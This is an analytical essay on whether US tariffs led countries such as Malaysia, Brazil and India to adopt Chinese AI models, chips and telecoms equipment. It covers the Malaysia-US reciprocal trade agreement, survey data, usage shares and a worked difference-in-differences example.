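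In May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's models on servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. She called it "a national declaration" and, according to the news site Domino Theory, presented it as the first national-scale deployment of its kind outside China. Huawei, Skyvast and Leadyo were behind the project.

The government withdrew its endorsement the next day. The trade ministry said that private companies were running the project and that the government had not officially endorsed it, but the ministry did not forbid the project. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia remained "fiercely independent" in the rivalry between the United States and China.

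Teo said she wanted Chinese technology because Malaysia had been held back by foreign infrastructure, dependence on other countries' cloud services and barriers to high-performance computing. She did not give tariffs as a reason. By barriers, she probably meant the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export control that would have capped Malaysia at 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027 while leaving 18 close American allies uncapped. The Trump administration scrapped the rule shortly before her speech. Her remarks suggest that chip controls pushed at least one Malaysian official towards China, even though the rule never took full effect.

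Both tariffs and chip controls could explain the reversal. Malaysia had begun talks with the US covering both on May 6, and a Malaysian delegation was in Washington soon after the announcement. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, responded to the Huawei project by warning that "the full Chinese stack is here". He tied it to the export rule and did not mention tariffs. A few days before Teo spoke, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Ascend chips could breach American export controls.

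The relative size of the projects gave Malaysia another reason to be careful. The Huawei plan involved 3,000 chips, while a planned Oracle project in Malaysia could hold up to 131,000 Nvidia chips, over forty times as many. The Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle investments that Domino Theory lists add up to roughly $21 billion. Endangering these for the Huawei plan would have been a very poor decision, whatever tariff Malaysian exporters faced.

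### What Malaysia promised in October 2025

Trump and Anwar signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on October 26, 2025. The United States had already cut Malaysia's tariff from 24% to 19% in August, during the talks (Yusof 2026, *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*). The economist Tham Siew Yean writes in Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* that 1,711 types of product would enter the United States duty-free. These products made up about 12% of Malaysia's exports to the United States.

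In return, Malaysia accepted unusually broad commitments on technology and security. The full text is in The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025):

- **Export controls (Article 5.2).** Malaysia must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". It must also make sure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" them.
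- **Import restrictions (Article 5.1).** If the United States restricts imports from a third country on security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timeline for one, to address a shared concern.
- **Digital trade (Article 3.3).** Malaysia must consult Washington before it signs a digital trade agreement with another country that threatens essential American interests.
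- **Other trade deals (Article 5.3).** If a new preferential trade deal threatens those interests and consultations fail, the United States may end the agreement and restore its April 2025 tariff.

Suppose Washington stops an American company from selling a chipmaking part to a factory in Shanghai. A Malaysian company that then sold the factory a substitute would be backfilling, and the Malaysian government would have to prevent the sale. It is less clear whether this duty also covers controls that Washington adds after the two leaders signed.

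The American government described this commitment more mildly than the agreement does. USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* mentions "cooperating on export controls and investment security", which sounds like much less than aligning with all of them.

The Malaysian trade ministry said the agreement was a measured response to unilateral US tariffs and would protect jobs and export markets (The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront*). It also said Malaysia had kept full control of the negotiations. By describing the agreement as a response to the tariffs, the ministry openly acknowledged that they led Malaysia to negotiate. This is the best evidence from either country for the claim that tariffs give Washington something to trade away.

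The dispute in Malaysia was mostly about Article 5.1. Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, argued that Malaysia would have to act only "if necessary", under its own laws and on problems both countries shared. Azmin Ali, an opposition politician and former trade minister, called the article the "most damaging clause" and said it would force Malaysia to copy American bans on Chinese or Russian goods. Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns* reported both views.

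The wording partly supports Zafrul, because it limits Malaysia's duty to shared concerns and lets Malaysia negotiate the timing. But no independent body decides whether a concern is shared. If Washington thinks Malaysia has broken the agreement, Article 7.4 allows it to respond under American law, which could mean a higher tariff. In practice, the American interpretation would probably count for more than Malaysia's.

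### After the Supreme Court ruling

Malaysia began to back away from the deal before the ruling, while the 19% tariff was still in force. In December 2025, the month he became trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani signalled that he wanted to renegotiate, and Anwar said much the same in January. Tham attributes the delay in ratifying to a domestic backlash over the agreement's imbalances and its effect on national sovereignty.

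In mid-March 2026, about three weeks after the Court ruled, Johari said the agreement was "null and void". The government backed away from this the next day and then confirmed it the day after, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. Neither side had issued a written notice of termination, according to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026). A party that wants to leave must give 180 days' written notice.

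The statement mattered more politically than legally, because the agreement can't take effect until both sides certify that they have completed their legal procedures. In July Johari said the government would carry out assessments and consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify the agreement (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). Tham points out that the security clauses never depended on the emergency tariff law, so Washington could keep them and base the tariffs on another law.

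Malaysia has had little reason to hurry to ratify its October agreement with the United States or to leave it. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) reported that trade between the two countries grew by 10.1% in the first four months of 2026 without ratification. Formally leaving could also have put Malaysia's lower tariff at risk. In July Washington set a 10% tariff for Malaysia and 12.5% for Thailand, Vietnam, Singapore and the Philippines. Yusof reports that the lower rate depends on reforms Malaysia promised on forced labour, and the October agreement includes a promise to ban imports made with forced labour.

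Johari had declared the deal void, but by November he was relying on it. Washington had proposed a further 18% tariff on Malaysia, which would raise the total from 10% to 28% (The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026)). He argued that the total must not exceed the agreed 19% and that Malaysia should keep the benefit of having signed early, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026).

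His legal case is weak even if the agreement survives. Article 7.4 expressly allows either side to impose additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices, and Washington uses this provision to justify the new tariffs. Malaysia therefore offered broad and lasting commitments in exchange for a rate that the United States could raise again. Other governments considering such a deal have good reason to take that risk into account.

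### Chip controls without a working trade agreement

Malaysia has helped enforce American chip controls even though it never ratified its promise to do so. In July 2025, during the tariff talks, it began requiring permits for re-exporting American AI chips.

The November 2026 chip rules require companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get US licences for the most advanced chips. In late 2026, Washington also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six affiliates on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with any of the seven companies. Johari asked Washington for a list of companies importing Nvidia's chips because Malaysian customs officials lacked complete records, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*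 (2026).

The tariff proposal came out the same month, so timing alone can't show which pressure worked. The content of Malaysia's response is better evidence, because copying an American blacklist and trying to trace American chips is what a country would do if it feared losing its chip supply. Tariffs may have added to the pressure, but they don't particularly explain the request for a list of Nvidia's customers.

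Anwar has also set limits on this cooperation. On December 1 he told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies be exported only to the United States. He said "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). But he would not accept terms that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market. Days later he told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the damage, because the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of jobs (The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026)).

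Malaysia has not distanced itself from China either. Anwar said in November that the country leaned to neither side, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with (The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026)). Johari argued for the 19% ceiling when he spoke to reporters at an event for a Malaysian assembly plant of the Chinese carmaker BYD (Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026)). If Article 5.1 were in force and Washington asked Malaysia to match its ban on Chinese software in connected cars, that plant could be at risk.

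### Did tariffs pull or push?

India's US tariff rate in late 2025 was more than twice Malaysia's. India nevertheless joined the American coalition on technology and kept its strictest limits on Chinese apps and phone networks, while Malaysia stayed open to Chinese investment. This is the opposite of what we would expect if tariffs pushed countries towards China. India's border with China explains the difference much better than tariffs do. The two countries have fought there within the past decade, while Malaysia's dispute with Beijing, over the South China Sea, has been far less violent.

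The claim that tariffs pull countries towards the United States is better supported, but mainly for what countries promise. Malaysia agreed to sweeping clauses in return for a lower US tariff, then put off ratifying them and disowned them soon after the Court removed the tariff threat. India made trade concessions for a lower rate and also slowed down after the ruling. India's cooperation on supply chains and Malaysia's on chip smuggling have lasted, and these are areas where each country wants American technology or fears losing it.

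Tariffs still did some damage to trust. Malaysia signed a trade deal early, yet the tariff proposed in November could raise its total rate from 10% to well above the 19% it agreed to. India faced a 50% tariff for buying oil that other countries were also buying. Both governments have responded by hedging, but neither has retaliated by offering Chinese suppliers a larger role in its AI systems. Price or industrial need explains most of their openings to China.

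Malaysia's talks with Washington run until the end of March 2027 and should show more clearly whether tariffs are needed to win cooperation. If Malaysia ratifies the alignment clauses in return for the 19% ceiling, tariffs will have secured a lasting commitment on technology. If the talks fail and Malaysia keeps policing Nvidia's chips anyway, the export controls alone will have been enough.

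## Do countries hit by tariffs adopt more Chinese technology?

US tariffs have not pushed Canada, India or Malaysia into adopting Chinese AI on a large scale. Those three countries could easily be exceptions, but data from many more countries mostly show the same pattern. People think better of China than they did before the tariffs and use its AI models far more, but neither change was clearly larger in countries facing higher US tariffs. Exports of Chinese AI chips have barely begun, mainly because Huawei can't make enough of them.

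### The claim and how to test it

In April 2025, about a week after Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right American think tank, said they could be a "massive gift" to China (Goldman, 2025, *How Trump's tariffs could fuel China's AI push*). Thierer thought the tariffs would discourage investment in technology and weaken alliances, so American allies might turn to China for technology. Huawei had telecoms equipment to sell them, and Chinese AI models were free. He also warned that the equipment might expose buyers to surveillance and give Beijing leverage over them.

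Thierer's evidence at the time was that EU officials suddenly wanted to talk to China. Better evidence would show countries adopting Chinese technology faster after April 2025 than before, with the largest increases where US tariffs were highest. It would also have to rule out other reasons for switching, such as price.

Discussions of the claim often conflate four outcomes: what people think of China, how much their country trades with it, which AI models they use, and whether they buy Chinese chips, cloud services or telecoms equipment. These can easily diverge. Someone in São Paulo might distrust the Chinese government but drive a Chinese car, use DeepSeek and work for a bank that keeps its data on Amazon's servers. The outcomes also differ in how long they last. A programmer can replace one AI model with another in an afternoon, but a phone company keeps its network for a decade or more.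 Equipment purchases therefore matter most for alliances, and favourable opinions least.

### Opinion of China

*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, conducted from February to May 2026. In the 20 countries where Pew has asked every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36%, and the median for China rose from 32% to 46%. More people have a favourable view of China than of the United States in 25 of the 36 countries. The United States leads in only six, including India, Japan and South Korea.

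The American pollster Gallup found a smaller gap in 2025. Across more than 130 countries, a median of 36% approved of China's leadership and 31% of America's, according to *China overtakes US in global leadership approval* (Zhu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily.

Schulman and colleagues give 2023 and 2026 figures for twelve countries where opinion of the United States and opinion of China each moved by at least 8 points. The table groups these countries by the main US tariff they faced in late 2025 and averages the changes within each group.

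| Countries | Main US tariff, late 2025 | Change in favourable view of the US | Change in favourable view of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Australia, Britain | 10% | −18 points | +16 points |
| Seven EU countries | 15% | −28 points | +16 points |
| Indonesia | 19% | −26 points | +23 points |
| Canada | 35% on goods outside the North American trade agreement | −24 points | +30 points |

Opinion of the United States fell much more in the EU countries than in the 10% group, but opinion of China rose by the same amount in both. So people who come to think less of the United States don't necessarily think better of China. Canada and Indonesia fit the claim better, although Canadians had also heard Trump talk of annexing their country. Brazil fits it badly. It faced a 50% tariff, the highest of any country in Pew's annual series, but it is not among the twelve, so opinion there of at least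 one of the two powers moved by less than 8 points.

Other events could explain much of the shift. Michigan Public (2026) notes that the United States and Israel went to war with Iran during the survey period. Trump's threats over Greenland had angered Europeans shortly before. Views of China had also begun to improve earlier. *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026) traces the recovery to lows during the pandemic. In Italy, for example, favourable views rose from 31% in 2022 to 45% in early 2025 and 51% in 2026, so most of the increase came before the tariffs had time to affect opinion.

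Differences in income make it harder to tell whether tariffs change a country's opinion of China. Silver and colleagues find a correlation of −0.50 between a country's GDP per person and its opinion of China, so income accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Many poorer countries also faced higher US tariffs than rich allies did. Countries with high tariffs would therefore tend to view China more favorably even if tariffs had no effect on opinion.

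### Trade with China

According to China's customs administration, Chinese exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025. Exports to Africa rose by about a quarter, to Southeast Asia by about 13% and to the EU by about 8%, so China's total exports still grew.

This is consistent with Chinese goods being diverted from the American market. A discount on Chinese solar panels gives an African importer a reason to buy them even without a grievance against Washington.

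The growth also continues an older trend. The Atlantic Council's *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South* notes that China exported more to the global South in 2023 than to the United States, the EU, Japan and Australia. China's high-tech exports rose from just over $400 billion in 2004 to $1.5 trillion in 2023.

Some of the growth in trade with China comes from American demand rather than a move away from the United States. RUSI's *Limits of Economic Deterrence in the US-China Tech Competition*, a 2025 commentary from a British think tank, reports that Chinese manufacturers have been moving production to Vietnam since 2018. If a Vietnamese factory imports more Chinese parts to make laptops for American shoppers, Vietnam's trade with China rises.

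Economists have methods for separating such effects. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) studies trade between pairs of 32 major economies, during the Cold War and since 1991. It removes the effects of anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given year, such as a recession, and of permanent features of each pair, such as distance or a shared language. In both periods, it finds that two countries trade more than usual in years when their governments are friendlier than usual.

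That study examines how politics and trade move together between the same two countries, and it doesn't cover the 2025 tariffs. Thierer's claim involves a third country, because an American tariff on Brazil is supposed to bring Brazil closer to China. A researcher could adapt the study's design to test this claim by checking whether Brazil's trade with China grew faster after the tariff than its trade with Germany or Japan. If all three grew equally, Brazil was looking for new partners generally. If only trade with China grew, and China's exports to countries similar to Brazil did not, that would be evidence of a turn to China.

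### Use of Chinese AI models

Chinese models' share of worldwide AI use rose from around 1% to about 15% in the year to November 2025, according to an estimate by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited in TrendForce's *Chinese AI Models Reportedly Hit ~15% Global Share in Nov. 2025* (2026).

*Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) reports a higher figure, from a study by the model service OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Gizmochina, the study covered 100 trillion tokens, and the Chinese share was 1.2% in late 2024. The share peaked at nearly 30% in some weeks but averaged about 13% over the year, which is close to Nikkei's estimate. By mid-2026, the Chinese share of OpenRouter's traffic was above 60%.

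Downloads show the same growth. The Wire China reported that by mid-2025, developers were downloading more Chinese models than models from any other country on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Download counts are a rough measure, since a single company's software may fetch the same model thousands of times.

These totals combine countries with high and low tariff rates, so they cannot test the claim about tariffs. Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share by country are more useful. *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ClickOrlando, gives 89% for China, 56% for Belarus and 49% for Cuba, with low shares in North America and Europe.

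Belarus and Cuba don't fit the claim well. Trump left both out of the April 2025 tariffs because American sanctions already blocked most trade with them, and DeepSeek did well there because American AI services are restricted. In many other places, its share was higher where it was the default chatbot on phones made by Huawei and other Chinese companies. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) also describes growing Chinese momentum in Africa and attributes DeepSeek's success to how accessible it is. Microsoft sells competing products, so it has some interest in presenting DeepSeek as a threat, but its explanation is plausible.

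DeepSeek may have a large share of a country's AI users but still reach very few people if AI use there is low. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* estimates that 60.9% of Singapore's working-age population used AI in the second half of 2025. If one in ten of those users chose DeepSeek, about 6% of working-age people would use it. In a country where only 10% of working-age people used AI, DeepSeek would reach 5% of the working-age population even if half of AI users chose it.

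### A worked comparison

Researchers could test whether tariffs lead countries to adopt more Chinese technology with a method called difference-in-differences. They would measure how much the use of Chinese AI models rose in countries facing high tariffs, then subtract the rise in countries facing low tariffs, which shows roughly what would have happened without the high tariffs.

| Chinese share of AI model use | September 2024 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
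|---|---|---|---|
| High-tariff countries | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Low-tariff countries | 1% | 4% | 21% |

The tariffs begin in April 2025. Someone who looked only at the high-tariff countries would see the share rise by 20 points and might blame the tariffs for all of it. But it also rose by 17 points in the low-tariff countries. The estimated effect of the higher tariffs is the difference:

(25 − 5) − (21 − 4) = 3 points

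Even 3 points is probably too high. That estimate assumes both groups would have gained the same amount without the tariffs, but in the six months before the tariffs, the high-tariff countries gained 4 points and the others gained 3. If the high-tariff countries had kept gaining 1 point more every six months, that would account for 2 of the 3 points in the following year.

The answer also depends on whether the researcher measures growth in percentage points or as a ratio. Over the last year the share grew fivefold in the high-tariff countries and slightly more than fivefold in the others, so as a ratio, growth was slightly slower where tariffs were higher. When a technology spreads this fast from almost nothing, a result that holds for only one of the two measures isn't convincing.

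This method can also miss a real effect. If Australians lost trust in American suppliers because they saw what happened to Brazil, Chinese models would gain in both groups, and the subtraction would remove the gain. A difference-in-differences study can show whether a country's own tariff rate mattered, but not whether the tariffs made the United States look unreliable everywhere.

### Chips, cloud services and phone networks

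Huawei has tried to sell its Ascend AI chips abroad since 2025, with little success. In May 2025 it confirmed that it had sold none in Malaysia (Fortune, 2025). It also offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, but only its second-best model, because it could not make enough of the better one.

In August 2026 Huawei bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government with 2,008 Ascend chips. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) notes that a sale would be the first confirmed export of these chips, though the whole order would match only a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. The US State Department tried to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September, after Xi visited Cairo, Egypt announced a $1 billion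 data centre built on Nvidia technology. It is unclear what became of Huawei's bid.

That same month Malaysia was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a national AI project worth about $494 million. Stan (2026) wrote in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before, and nobody had signed anything. The Trump administration then pressed Prime Minister Anwar for an American role in the project. *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (The Star, 2026) reported that by December Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese.

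Egypt and Malaysia have come closest to buying these chips, but tariffs don't explain why. Egypt faced only the 10% baseline in 2025. Malaysia's general rate had fallen from 19% to 10% months before it considered the 910C.

Huawei's production is a much bigger constraint. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei could not meet demand even within China and had raised the price of one leading chip by 60%. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, about 80 times the number in the Egyptian bid. Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's output will remain tiny compared with Nvidia's, even on very generous assumptions.

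The lack of exports is weak evidence against Thierer's claim, because some governments may want Huawei's chips but be unable to get them. Cloud services could reveal more of this demand, since customers can rent computing power without importing hardware. Huawei began selling access to its Ascend 950 chips to customers outside China on November 30, 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Sales of this service by country over the next year would be a good measure of that demand.

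Chinese telecoms equipment was already widespread before the tariffs. The Atlantic Council counted over 750 Chinese-financed telecoms and computing projects, worth more than $70 billion, in 122 countries between 2000 and 2021. Chinese companies reportedly charge 30% to 40% less than their American and European competitors. New financing has tapered off since 2020, so the expansion was already slowing when the tariffs began.

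These networks may still influence what countries buy next. Cronin and Lai argue in *How the US Can Counter China’s Emerging Tech Trap* that the more layers of a Chinese system a country adopts, the harder it becomes to leave it. Huawei already dominates Indonesia's 5G networks, for example, and could add AI services. The argument is reasonable for networks and cloud services, but much weaker for an open-weight model that a company runs on its own machines.

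### Tariff rates and coalition membership

The table shows the tariff rates on twelve countries at the end of August 2025 and the coalition each country later joined. The rates include the extra duties on Brazil and India but don't account for exemptions or tariffs on particular industries.

| Country | US tariff, August 2025 | Coalition by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 50% | WAICO |
| India | 50% | Pax Silica |
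| Laos | 40% | WAICO |
| Serbia | 35% | WAICO |
| Kazakhstan | 25% | Both |
| Vietnam | 20% | WAICO |
| Indonesia | 19% | WAICO |
| Pakistan | 19% | WAICO |
| Philippines | 19% | Pax Silica |
| Japan | 15% | Pax Silica |
| South Korea | 15% | Pax Silica |
| Britain | 10% | Pax Silica |

The six countries that joined only WAICO, the Chinese-led body, faced an average tariff of about 31%, compared with about 22% for the five that joined only Pax Silica, the American-led one. At first sight, this supports the idea that tariffs push countries towards China.

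But these are only twelve of about sixty members, and the United States did not set the rates at random. It based its original April 2025 rates largely on its trade deficits with each country, then lowered many of them in negotiations, where close allies often had more to offer. The April tariffs also excluded Russia, Belarus and Cuba, yet all three joined WAICO.

Older political alignments predict coalition membership better than the tariffs do. *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism* (2026), a study of tariff revenue, sorts America's trading partners by their UN votes in 2023 and 2024. It classes Britain, Japan and South Korea as aligned with the United States, and Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam as not aligned. Those votes, cast before the tariffs, correctly predict the coalition of all seven countries except India. India's case shows that a high tariff doesn't always lead a country to China,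 but the table can't show how often a tariff has that effect.

### Brazil

Brazil looks at first like the best case for the claim. In July 2025 Trump raised the tariff on many Brazilian goods to 50%, citing the prosecution of his ally, former president Jair Bolsonaro, and Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. He exempted aircraft, orange juice and hundreds of other products, and added coffee and beef to the exemptions in November. The following summer, Brazil became a founding member of WAICO.

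Brazil and China were close long before the tariff. They helped found the BRICS group of emerging economies, and China has been Brazil's largest trading partner since 2009. Brazil also let its phone companies use Huawei equipment in their 5G networks years before the tariff. It might well have joined WAICO without pressure from Trump. India is also a founding member of BRICS and faced the same 50% rate, but it joined Pax Silica.

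Brazil's desire for its own AI also predates the tariff. In July 2024, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva presented a plan to spend $4 billion on supercomputing. The Atlantic Council quotes him asking why Brazil should rely on AI from "China, the United States, South Korea, or Japan".

On chips, the initiative has come mostly from Huawei. In an interview in Rio de Janeiro in June, ten months after the 50% tariff took effect, the head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business said the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in the region, but gave no timeline (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

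Brazilian opinion is split almost evenly, with 47% viewing the United States favourably and 46% viewing China favourably. These views follow domestic politics closely. Schulman and colleagues found that 58% of Brazilians on the right viewed the United States favourably, compared with 30% on the left. For China, the figures were 40% on the right and 57% on the left. A tariff imposed partly in defence of a right-wing politician may simply have reinforced this division.

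The American chip rules of November 2026 also cover Brazil. If Brazilian companies start renting computing power from Huawei next year, the chip rules will be a more direct explanation than a tariff on Brazilian exports.

### Other reasons to choose Chinese technology

The first problem with using tariffs to explain Chinese models' success is timing. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on January 20, 2025, more than two months before the broad tariffs. R1 matched leading American models on many tasks, and anyone could download it for free. RUSI noted that Amazon's cloud business was soon offering DeepSeek's models to customers, so even American companies were helping them spread.

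Price is probably the main reason they kept growing. By the summer of 2026, one of DeepSeek's best models cost a small fraction of what Anthropic's Fable 5 did. That difference is enough to explain why a start-up in Nairobi would choose the cheaper model, even without any loss of trust. Open weights are a separate advantage because they let buyers keep their data at home, as India planned to do with DeepSeek.

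Chinese models also got better. Cronin and Lai cite an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that China's lag behind the United States shrank from about nine months to four or five months in little more than a year. A buyer who rejected a Chinese model in 2024 because it was too weak could reasonably choose one in 2026.

US export controls may have contributed in two ways. They limited the supply of chips to China, and RUSI argues that this pushed developers such as DeepSeek to find cheaper ways of training models. That is plausible, though a company with plenty of chips would also want to save money. The controls also gave foreign buyers a reason to worry about American supply. As of July 2025, Washington had not approved chip shipments for several large deals in the Gulf, and Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports that some Trump officials feared Huawei would use the delay to win long-term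 customers there.

Price, quality and open weights changed for every country at once, so comparing high-tariff and low-tariff countries removes most of their effect. The effect of chip controls is much harder to separate from that of tariffs because the controls also varied by country. The Biden administration's short-lived chip rule of January 2025 set no cap on chip exports to 18 close allies, and most of them later got tariffs of 10% or 15%. Brazil, India and Vietnam faced both caps and higher tariffs. If these three adopted more Chinese technology than Britain and Japan, a researcher couldn't tell from that alone whether the tariffs or the chip rule was responsible.

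### Does the court ruling give a cleaner test?

The Supreme Court's ruling of February 20, 2026, is in some ways a better test than the tariffs of whether trade disputes lead countries to adopt Chinese technology. Trump chose the rates partly for political reasons, so countries facing higher rates already differed from those facing lower ones. The judges ruled on the wording of a 1977 law, and no country's choice of AI supplier affected the outcome.

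The ruling also lowered rates by very different amounts. Brazil's main rate fell from 50% to 10%, while India's and Malaysia's fell by less than 10 points. Britain's stayed at 10% because the stopgap tariff had the same rate as the one it replaced. If high tariffs had been driving countries to Chinese technology, growth in its use should have slowed in Brazil after February compared with Britain.

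Several things spoil the comparison. Many of Brazil's most important exports were already exempt, so the tariffs its exporters actually paid fell by much less than 40 points. The Iran war began eight days after the ruling and affected opinion of the United States almost everywhere. Pew's interviews started before the ruling and ended after it, so its annual figures can't separate the ruling's effect from the war's. Washington imposed new duties in July, so the lower rates lasted only five months, and the order on Anthropic's models came during that time.

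Removing a tariff also may not undo its effects. Suppose a Brazilian ministry chose a Chinese cloud provider in October 2025 because it no longer trusted the United States. It would probably not cancel a five-year contract in March because a court had lowered the duty on Brazilian machinery. Governments can quickly drop promises they made under threat, so the ruling is a better test of those promises than of technology they have already installed.

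It could still help with AI models, which are easy to switch. A researcher would need monthly figures on model use by country from about September 2025 to June 2026, ending before the June 12 order on Anthropic's models. OpenRouter, Microsoft and Hugging Face probably hold much of this data. Publishing it would do more to settle this question than another opinion poll.
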